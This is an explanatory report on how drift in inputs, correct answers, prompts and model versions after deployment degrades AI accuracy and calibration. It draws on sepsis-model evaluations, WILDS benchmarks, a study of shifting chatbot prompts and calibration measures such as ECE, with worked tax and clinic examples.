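# Detecting drift in deployed AI systems and its effects on performance and trust

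## What drift is and which parts of a deployed system can change

Drift is any change, after an AI system goes into use, in what people ask of it, who uses it, which answers are right, or the system itself. Operators measure drift against a reference period, when they knew the system worked acceptably. The data they keep from that period are called the reference sample.

Drift matters because most of the evidence that a system works dates from before the change. If a developer finds that a model is 90% accurate on a fixed set of questions before release, that figure carries over to next year only if next year's questions resemble the test questions and the right answers haven't changed. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers run most pre-release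 tests in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce real use. Their report, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring a system after release, along with the shortage of trustworthy correct answers to check a live system against.

### Inputs, answers and three types of shift

In this report, x stands for an input (a photograph, a patient's symptoms, a typed question) and y for the right answer to it, called the label. P(x) is the share of all inputs that look like x. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is how often y is the right answer when the input is x. P(x,y), the joint distribution, is how often x and y occur together.

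Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a cough with fever, and 30% of those have flu. Then 3% of all patients have a cough, a fever and flu. One can also count from the other end: 5% of patients have flu, 60% of flu patients have a cough with fever, and the product is again 3%. In symbols:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The main types of shift differ in which of these factors moves and which stays fixed.

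In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on pictures taken on sunny days. In winter, the pictures show snow. The correct labels for cars stay the same, but the detector was not trained on snowy pictures and may miss the cars in them.

In **label shift**, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, more patients have flu in flu season, but their symptoms are much like those of flu patients in summer. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that this assumption holds in real epidemics. Viruses mutate and vaccines work only partially, so a disease's symptoms can change along with its frequency, and then neither label shift nor covariate shift describes the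 change.

**Concept drift** is a change in P(y|x), which means the same input now has a different right answer. If a medical body lowers the cut-off for high blood pressure, for example, a reading that counted as normal last year now counts as high, even though blood pressure is measured the same way.

Label shift also changes P(y|x), as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) explain in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, so it can be mistaken for concept drift. If the clinic's flu rate rises from 5% to 20% and the symptoms of patients with and without flu stay the same, the chance that a patient with a cough and fever has flu goes from 30% to about 67%. An operator who learns the new flu rate can use it to recalculate the old model's probabilities, whereas correcting for concept drift requires new labeled examples.

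An operator cannot always identify the type of drift from the data alone. If symptoms perfectly separated flu from everything else, a rise in flu would meet the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. To identify the type, the operator also needs some knowledge of how the data arise.

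The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Many authors, including Barboza and colleagues, use "concept drift" for any change in P(x,y), then divide it into "real" drift, where the correct answers for given inputs change, and "virtual" drift, where the inputs change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) extends "concept shift" to include new categories, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses card fraud to illustrate a mixture of real and virtual drift, but classifies holiday shopping as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. The reverse fits the paper's own definitions better, though strictly each change involves some of both. Using "drift" for the whole family and "concept drift" only for changes in the correct answers avoids most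 of the confusion.

### Speed, season and harm

Any of these shifts can be sudden, as when COVID-19 changed what people bought, or gradual, with old and new patterns coexisting while the new one becomes more common. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives the example of a newspaper reader who reads more and more property news as she becomes interested in buying a flat. Gradual change is hard to detect early mainly because the first signs, like her first few property clicks, look like random noise. Some authors treat incremental drift, a long series of steps each too small to notice, as a separate category.

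Khan and Sadaoui count seasonal change, in which an old pattern returns, as drift, and give holiday spending as an example. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) does not, because changes such as the rise in temperature each summer belong to a well-known cycle that a model should have learned. In practice, whether seasonal change looks like drift depends on the reference sample. Every January looks like drift when compared with a sample from July, but not when compared with one that covers a whole year.

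Most change does no damage. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observe that real data shift constantly and often benignly, and Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that, for raising alarms, the line between harmful and benign shifts matters more than the one between covariate and label shift. A shift is harmful when it pushes the error rate past a tolerance that the operator set beforehand. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, write the condition, following Podkopaev and Ramdas, as

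R̄(t) > R₀ + ε

Here R₀ is the error rate under the original conditions, R̄(t) is the average error rate from the start of monitoring up to time t, and ε is the tolerance. If R₀ is 10% and ε is 5 percentage points, the condition holds once R̄(t) exceeds 15%.

An error rate averaged over the full record is slow to reflect a recent change. If the error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 15%. Averaging over only a recent window shows the change sooner, but the estimate is noisier.

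### The moving parts of a generative system

P(x,y) describes the questions and their right answers, but not the system that answers them. A generative system, which writes text or code in reply to a request, has several parts, and often no single organisation controls all of them.

The first part that can change is the users, and with them the prompts they type. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied English prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They compared batches of prompts using MAUVE, a measure of how much two bodies of text overlap, where scores near zero mean a large difference. Earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54, while prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, averaged 0.05. In this collection,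 prompts differed far more between places than over time, and models tuned on one population's prompts did worse on another's. Using the system also changes users, who learn what it is good for and ask differently. A participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report called this "interpretive drift."

Facts about the world also change. Users can ask "What is the tax-free allowance this year?" in the same words for a decade while the correct answer changes every spring. This is a pure case of concept drift, and a model trained on old text will keep giving the old figure unless it receives the new one.

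That something is usually retrieval, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The documents can then change too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that new model versions, edited prompt templates and an updated document collection can all alter behaviour with no visible change to the host application's code. *RADE* (2026) adds tools and policies to the list, and recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of old cases and a new set of shifted ones.

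The operator's instructions can also change. These are the standing text (or "system prompt") that the model receives before the user's first message. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three unrelated changes to the product around the model, whose weights (the numbers set by training) had not changed. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added on 16 April and removed on 20 April after finding that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Each of the three changes affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

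The last part that can change is the model itself. Most operators rent their model from a provider and access it by name over the internet. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had rented models act as venture investors evaluating founders who differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the September 2025 audit of four models, the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. Facchini uses "version drift" for cases where the name still refers to the same model but the provider changes how it serves it, and "product drift" for cases where the provider replaces or removes the model. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) uses "version drift" more loosely, for any update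 or retuning by the provider.

### Two groups and two ways to lose accuracy

Suppose an assistant answers tax questions from two groups. Group A consists of employees, who ask mostly simple questions, and the assistant answers 95% of them correctly. Group B consists of self-employed people, who have more complicated finances, and it answers 70% of their questions correctly. At launch, 80% of questions come from group A and 20% from group B, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

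| | Mix (A/B) | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 80/20 | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Case 1: the mix changes | 40/60 | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| Case 2: a rule changes | 80/20 | 85% | 70% | 82% |

In case 1, covariate shift occurs because the service becomes popular with the self-employed. Accuracy drops by ten points because more of the users are now people for whom the assistant was never very good, although no individual user gets worse service than before. If the mix had moved the other way, to 95/5, accuracy would have risen to almost 94%, and an alarm about the changed inputs would have flagged a harmless change.

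In case 2, the same people ask the same questions, but the legislature has changed a deduction for employees. One in ten of group A's questions now gets an answer that was right last year but is now wrong. This is concept drift. With a tolerance of 5 points, both cases are harmful.

An operator can detect case 1 from the inputs if the logs record who is asking. Often they don't, and Rao and colleagues list poor knowledge of who the users are as a gap. Because the operator measured accuracy of 95% and 70% at launch, they can calculate the new 80% without grading any new answers. In case 2, the same calculation gives 90%, because the mix is still 80/20 and the formula still uses the old 95%.

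A monitor that uses only the questions cannot detect the rule change in case 2, however it analyzes them. The questions are exactly those that would have arrived had the law stayed the same, so any number the monitor computes from them is also the same, and no threshold on that number can separate the two situations. Barboza and colleagues prove more generally that if the process that determines the right answer changes, and none of the recorded inputs depends on that answer, then P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same.

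Monitoring the assistant's answers does not reveal case 2 either, because the assistant still gives the same answers as before. If a faulty model update had caused the same ten-point drop for group A, an operator could detect it by replaying old test questions and seeing that the answers had changed. After a change in the law, the replayed answers would be the same as before. Detecting case 2 requires information from outside the exchange, such as a tax adviser's grades for a sample of recent answers or word from a colleague who reads the news.

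Real rule changes are seldom as hard to detect as this one. People hear about a new law and ask about it, so the inputs change too. The operator can take that as a hint that something has changed, but can't tell from it how much performance has dropped.

### Calibration, trust calibration and reliance

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the tax assistant is calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. González and colleagues stress that calibration is specific to a particular sample, so a model calibrated on one sample will generally not be calibrated on another where outcomes occur in different proportions.

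Trust calibration applies the same idea to people. Their trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the case in front of them. A self-employed user who believed the "90% accurate" figure at launch trusted the assistant 20 points too much, even though the figure was correct.

Reliance is whether people accept, check or override an answer. It can differ from the trust they report, since someone who says they doubt the assistant may still accept every answer on a busy day. An employee who stopped checking answers at launch accepted one wrong answer in every twenty before the rule change and accepts three in every twenty after it.

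## How far performance falls when users, places and periods change

When researchers test a working model on new hospitals, new users or later years, its accuracy sometimes falls by more than 20 percentage points and sometimes barely changes. The size of the drop depends heavily on the comparison. A model can score worse in a new place because the place is unfamiliar, the cases there are harder, or the people checking it define the right answer differently. Several well-known figures combine the effects of these causes.

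### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a healthcare software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6 out of 100, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all sepsis cases, whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time.

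Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

A good part of the difference between Epic's results and Michigan's comes from measuring performance differently, rather than from moving the model to a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician ordered treatment or tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. That makes the task harder, because a model gets no credit for flagging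 sepsis that a clinician has just recognized. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. The 0.63 is therefore good evidence that the model did badly at the job Michigan needed done, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much performance fell because of the move.

In other external tests of the same model, AUCs ranged from 0.47 (worse than random guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

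Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, after each had tuned it on its own past patients. The old version ran silently alongside it, so both scored the same people. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

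Sepsis alerts still performed differently across sites after local tuning. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. At those thresholds, 13% of Michigan's alerts were correct, compared with 25% of Emory's. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

Michigan again had the lowest AUC of the four, even though this version was trained on Michigan patients, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the result. The two sites with the lowest AUCs were both large academic centres with high rates of sepsis, and patients with and without sepsis may be harder to tell apart there. If so, that could also explain some of the 2021 shortfall. But the site comparison is flawed because the researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and only 10% of Emory's. The excluded patients had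 met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before any blood count was available.

### The alerts that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan turned off the first version's alerts. Nurses had complained that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and attribute them to the pandemic's effect on who was in the hospital. They write that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now just as well mean a virus, which would be concept drift.

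*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared sepsis alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with those in the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

Part of the doubling came from a fall in the number of patients, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and sent healthier patients home. Had the number of alerts stayed at 953 a day, the share of patients with alerts would still have risen to 14%. The extra 410 alerts a day may have been false alarms, or correct warnings about very ill people. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the case does not show how far performance fell. Switching the alerts off could still have been sensible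 because, as Wong, Cao and colleagues point out, many hospitals built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong response.

### Tissue slides from another hospital

Performance loss is easier to measure on benchmarks, because researchers already have the correct answers. *WILDS* (2020) contains ten datasets that test models on data from new places, new people or later periods, or on how well they serve particular groups. In one of them, Camelyon17, the model must decide whether small square images of lymph node tissue contain breast cancer. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that about 302,000 training images come from 30 slides at three hospitals, and about 85,000 test images come from 10 slides at another hospital. Half the images in each set contain tumour, so a change in how common tumours are cannot explain a drop in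 performance.

The model's accuracy was 93.2% on fresh images from the original hospitals and 70.3% at the new one. The fresh images came from the same 30 slides as the training images, so the 93.2% probably overstates the model's accuracy. Results also varied by chance, with accuracy typically moving by 5 or 6 points in either direction when the researchers repeated the same training procedure.

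A model's performance at one new hospital is a poor guide to its performance at the next. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a Camelyon17 model that reached 96.6% at its training hospitals but only 78.7% at one new hospital and 67.3% at another, drops of about 18 and 29 points.

The likely cause is that laboratories stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, and a model can learn to recognise the laboratory. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models, which developers train on large collections of slides and then reuse for many tasks. All ten strongly encoded the hospital a slide came from, and their internal representations predicted the hospital more reliably than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on these models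 mistook one cancer for another, images of other cancers from the same hospital caused the errors.

### Telling an unfamiliar place from a hard one

A model might find 90% of wheat heads in photographs of European fields but only 75% in photographs of North American ones. The 15-point drop could arise because the model was not trained on North American fields, or because some of those fields are denser, which makes wheat heads harder for anyone to pick out. To separate these causes, *WILDS* recommends training a second model on data that include the new place, then comparing both models on the same test data from that place.

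For wheat, the ordinary model scored 49.6% on the new fields, while a model also trained on images from those regions scored 63.3%. Because the test is essentially the same, the gap of nearly 14 points is a fair estimate of how much the shift lowered performance. Camelyon17's 23-point gap measures something different, since it compares results on images from different hospitals.

The same check can show that a shift did not cause a performance gap. The *WILDS* researchers trained a model to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. It did much worse for some racial groups and places than others. Training on the groups and places with the worst results did not narrow the gaps, so the researchers concluded that the records for those groups and places were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing. An operator who mistook the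 gaps for drift and retrained the model would not have narrowed them.

Shifts in place and time can also compound. In a *WILDS* dataset of satellite images, accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the images also came from a later period than the training data. An operator who tested the effects of region and period separately would have missed this difference.

There is less evidence about clinical models deployed over many years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) notes that researchers have developed and evaluated most clinical models on past records, and seldom in live use. One study of past records, *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For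 every 100 patients, of whom about 11 develop sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. This loss over most of a decade is real but moderate, and part of it may again have arisen because the later patients' outcomes were harder to predict.

### Shifts that did little harm

The *WILDS* figures do not measure how often shifts reduce performance, because the researchers deliberately picked datasets with large drops. In one dataset they left out, the model had to name the kinds of object in road scenes filmed from cars. Changes in driver, weather, time and location caused no substantial drop. Earlier studies had found that performance did drop on harder tasks using the same footage, such as tracing the outline of each object, so whether a shift reduces performance depends on the task as well as the data.

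A model that predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews also lost only a modest amount of performance under many of the changes in product category and period that the researchers tried. The 18-point gap that *WILDS* lists for Amazon reviews is between average accuracy and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy for reviewers at that level was about as low when the model had trained on their earlier reviews, so the gap was there from the start, like the self-employed users' 70% in the tax example.

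*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) found that models transferred successfully from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not the reverse. The study's monitoring detected no shift in the data when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, although Finlayson and colleagues had named this switch as a likely source of trouble. It did detect changes in how often a hospital ran two other blood tests. The troponin result is only partly reassuring, because what a reading means to doctors can change without much change in the overall data.

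In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to build a monitor that does not raise an alarm when the inputs change but accuracy does not fall.

### Language models and other people's prompts

Seegmiller and Preum also tested how differences between WildChat prompts affect a language model. Their method, LENS, works much like the wheat comparison. It compares a model trained on one group's prompts with an "oracle" trained on a new group's prompts. Both models answer questions from the new group.

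They began with 479,000 English prompts, each with the answer that an OpenAI model had given, and divided them in three ways:

- By time, into 12 equal batches in date order, which they call months.
- By user group, according to how early people had started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. Internet addresses stood in for users. This gave eight groups with enough data.
- By place, into nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

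Seegmiller and Preum paired training sets with prompts from a different month, user group or place, which gave 192 settings (64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places). The settings shared 27 training sets. On each set, they fine-tuned three small open models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B (the number before each B is billions of parameters), which made 81 models besides the oracles. Fine-tuning taught each model to imitate the OpenAI answers in its training set, typically 10,000 of them, or 5,000 for places. In each setting, the model and its oracle then answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, picked the better answer or declared a tie.

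To measure how far apart the two sets of prompts were, LENS mainly uses MAUVE, whose inventors designed it to compare machine-written text with human text. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content, sorts similar prompts into clusters, and works out what share of each set falls into each cluster. Call these shares P for the training prompts and Q for the new ones. MAUVE blends them in varying proportions:

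R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

It then measures how far P and Q lie from each blend and combines these distances into one score, the area under a curve. The score is low if prompts common in either set are rare in the other. Two random batches of WildChat prompts scored 0.96, which is roughly the score to expect when there is no shift.

| New prompts differ by | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
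|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The published rates add up to slightly less than 100%.)

The paper's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)." The 73% is the average share of head-to-head comparisons that the models lost to their oracles, not a fall in accuracy, which the study did not measure. A loss rate measures how often the oracle's answer was better, but not by how much. If every oracle answer were very slightly better, the loss rate would be 100%, yet users might never notice the difference.

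A loss rate should also be compared with the rate expected from two equally good models, not with zero. If two such models tied 16% of the time, each would lose 42% of comparisons. Against that baseline, losing 44% and winning 37% across time periods is a small disadvantage. Excluding ties, the oracle won 54% of comparisons across time periods, 98% across user groups and 99% across places.

### How much the LENS results support

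Prompts differed least between user groups, as measured by MAUVE, yet models lost about twice as often across user groups as over time. The three other measures in the study also put user groups closest to no shift. Using the size of the shift to predict the damage would therefore have wrongly ranked changes over time as more harmful than changes in user group.

The low loss rate over time may partly reflect the oracle's smaller advantage in that comparison. For user groups and places, the oracle trained only on data from the new group or place, while the model it was compared with trained on none of it. For time, their training data overlapped. When the test prompts came from month 5, for example, the oracle trained on a sample from months 0 to 5 and the other model on a sample from months 0 to 2. Half of the oracle's pool was therefore also available to the other model, and only a sixth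 came from month 5.

Prompts from California and Tokyo were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time. Yet a model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's, compared with 44% for shifts over time. Either MAUVE fails to capture an important difference between the prompts, or the difference in oracles accounts for much of the gap. An oracle trained only on the newest month would help show which explanation is right.

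Within each type of shift, larger shifts tended to come with larger losses. Tokyo's 77% is well below the 88% average for places, and losses over time grew as the gap between training and testing lengthened. But with 100 prompts per setting, chance alone moves a loss rate by about 5 points, which is also how much any one model's rates varied across the 64 time settings. The trend over time is therefore visible only in averages across settings.

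The oracle beat its rival nearly 50 to 1 across user groups and more than 80 to 1 across places, although both started as the same base model and learned from the same family of OpenAI models. To look for an explanation, Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts. Later prompts were longer and more specific about format, and heavy users often pasted in templates. One template, for a very short chat message and nothing else, turned up several times. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but near copies could remain, so an oracle may have been trained on almost the same prompts it was later tested on. A model that had learned curt replies from one group's template would also do badly with people who wanted an essay. Either effect would make the rival lose heavily even if its general ability were not much worse.

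The study compares random batches of prompts to show what MAUVE looks like without a shift, but it has no similar control for the loss rate, such as a contest between two models trained on separate samples from the same group. Seegmiller and Preum told GPT-4o to ignore the order and length of the two answers, but they don't report swapping the order or checking its verdicts against human ones. They acknowledge that LLM judges have known biases. A bias towards the first answer would probably have affected all three types of shift, so it would not easily explain why the results for time were so different.

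The study tested no frontier general models, so it is unclear whether its findings apply to them. The models it did test had learned to follow instructions from at most 10,000 examples, all from one group of users. Model size made no visible difference within the range tested. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 89% of comparisons across user groups, and the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 88%, but frontier models are much larger. The prompts also date from 2023 and early 2024, when most people were still new to chatbots.

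The result applies most closely to a company that tunes a small model on its own customers' questions and then offers it in a new market. That company should take the result seriously, even if the true loss is smaller than 88% suggests. A general model has learned from a far wider range of people, and in *WILDS*, models trained on both old and new data usually did well on both. A frontier model would therefore probably lose less when its users change. How much less is unknown, so an operator who needs the number will have to grade answers separately for each group of users.

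## Why a model's stated confidence becomes wrong under drift

A model's calibration holds only for cases like those on which developers measured it. Suppose the tax assistant states 90% confidence in every answer. At launch it is calibrated, because 90% of its answers are correct. When the share of questions from self-employed people rises to 60%, its accuracy drops to 80%, but it still states 90% confidence.

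A better assistant would state 95% confidence to employees and 70% to the self-employed, matching its accuracy for each group, so the change in mix would not affect its calibration. Covariate shift damages calibration only when a model gives the same confidence to cases it is not equally likely to get right. Real models often do this, especially with kinds of input that were rare in training. The change in the tax rules would make even the better assistant miscalibrated, because it would still state 95% confidence to employees when only 85% of its answers to them were correct.

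### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the **expected calibration error**, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

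Here n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. After the rule change, 80% of the better assistant's answers have a stated confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 85%. For the other 20%, stated confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, up from zero.

A low ECE does not make a model useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model can get a perfect score by giving every case the overall average. In a clinic where 5% of patients have flu, a model that gave every patient a 5% chance would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish patients with flu from those without it. ECE also ignores direction, so a score of 0.08 can mean the model is overconfident or underconfident. For these reasons, many researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the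 probability a model gave and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), which improves when a model tells cases apart.

Both measures require labels. Averaging the model's own confidence to estimate its accuracy doesn't get around this, because the average contains the same error.

### Correcting for a change in how common an outcome is

Under label shift, an operator can repair the probabilities with a short calculation. It is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so 80% is odds of 4. If y = 1 means that a patient has a disease, and π is the share of patients who have it, Bayes' rule says:

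P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket on the right measures how much more typical these symptoms are of sick patients than of healthy ones. Label shift leaves it alone by definition. Only the second bracket, the prior odds, changes when the disease becomes rarer or more common. If the new share is π′, then:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

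A hospital calibrates a model when 20% of patients have a disease, and the model gives one patient an 80% probability of having it. The disease then becomes rarer, and only 5% of patients have it.

- The old odds for this patient are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
- The prior odds were 0.20 / 0.80 = 1/4 and are now 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19, so their ratio is 4/19, or about 0.21.
- The new odds are 4 × 4/19 = 16/19, or about 0.84, which is a probability of about 46%.

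The uncorrected model is 34 points too high for this patient, who has the same symptoms as last year's patients with a score of 80%. The rule works for any model that was calibrated at the old rate, even a crude one, because the model computes its score from the symptoms. Under label shift, the scores therefore keep their old distribution among sick patients and among healthy patients, just as the symptoms do.

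The hospital has to know the new rate. If it believed that 10% of patients had the disease when the true figure was 5%, the same calculation would give 64%, which is better than 80% but still much too high.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) lists recalibration among the steps that medical image classifiers need after a change in prevalence. The correction adds the same constant to every patient's predicted log odds. If some outcomes from the new population are available, an operator can find a suitable constant by adjusting it until the average predicted probability matches the observed rate.

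### Why the trick fails for concept drift

Suppose a calibrated model gives half of a clinic's patients a 30% chance of a disease and the other half a 10% chance, so 20% of patients have it overall. A new strain then swaps the two groups' risks. The symptoms, the model's scores and the overall disease rate stay the same. Correcting the scores by the ratio of new to old prior odds changes nothing, because that ratio is 1, but every patient's score is now wrong by 20 percentage points.

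The symptoms, the scores and the overall rate are the same whether or not the pattern has reversed, so even a cleverer formula based on them would not help, just as nobody could detect the rule change from the tax assistant's questions. The clinic needs outcomes for some recent patients in each half.

### How calibration changes as the shift grows

Covariate shift is harder to repair than label shift because the damage depends on how a particular model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. In the best-known early test, Ovadia and colleagues distorted images from CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (1,000 kinds) in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. The correct labels stayed the same. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and calibration worsened with every method they tested.

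One of those methods was temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a neural network. A network computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a single number, T, which the developer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. Another was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten separately trained networks.

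| ECE across all distortions | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped here, but less as the distortions got worse, because the developer fits T once, on clean images, and the overconfidence it has to remove keeps growing. On a third dataset, the model predicted clicks on advertisements, and the researchers scrambled some of its input categories. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE there from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

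Newer image models can become better calibrated under drift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer models were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, worse than an older and less accurate model. On ImageNet-V2, a separately collected set of test pictures, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

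Hekler and colleagues found that shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations of models, though by less in the newer one. Suppose a model states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays the same, it becomes perfectly calibrated because the drop in accuracy cancels its earlier underconfidence. But if the developer had already recalibrated it to state 90%, the same shift would leave it ten points overconfident. Hekler and colleagues observed this problem with recalibration in EVA, one of the newer models. Under the two most severe levels of distortion, every recalibration method they tried gave it a higher ECE than no recalibration.

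Results on real shifts are similarly mixed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on changes such as new scanners, other locations and different patients. Models that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. For single models, including some unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the temperature also helped, though it often made calibration worse on the original kind of data. The textures probably lower confidence on all data, which helps under shift but makes the model underconfident on familiar data.

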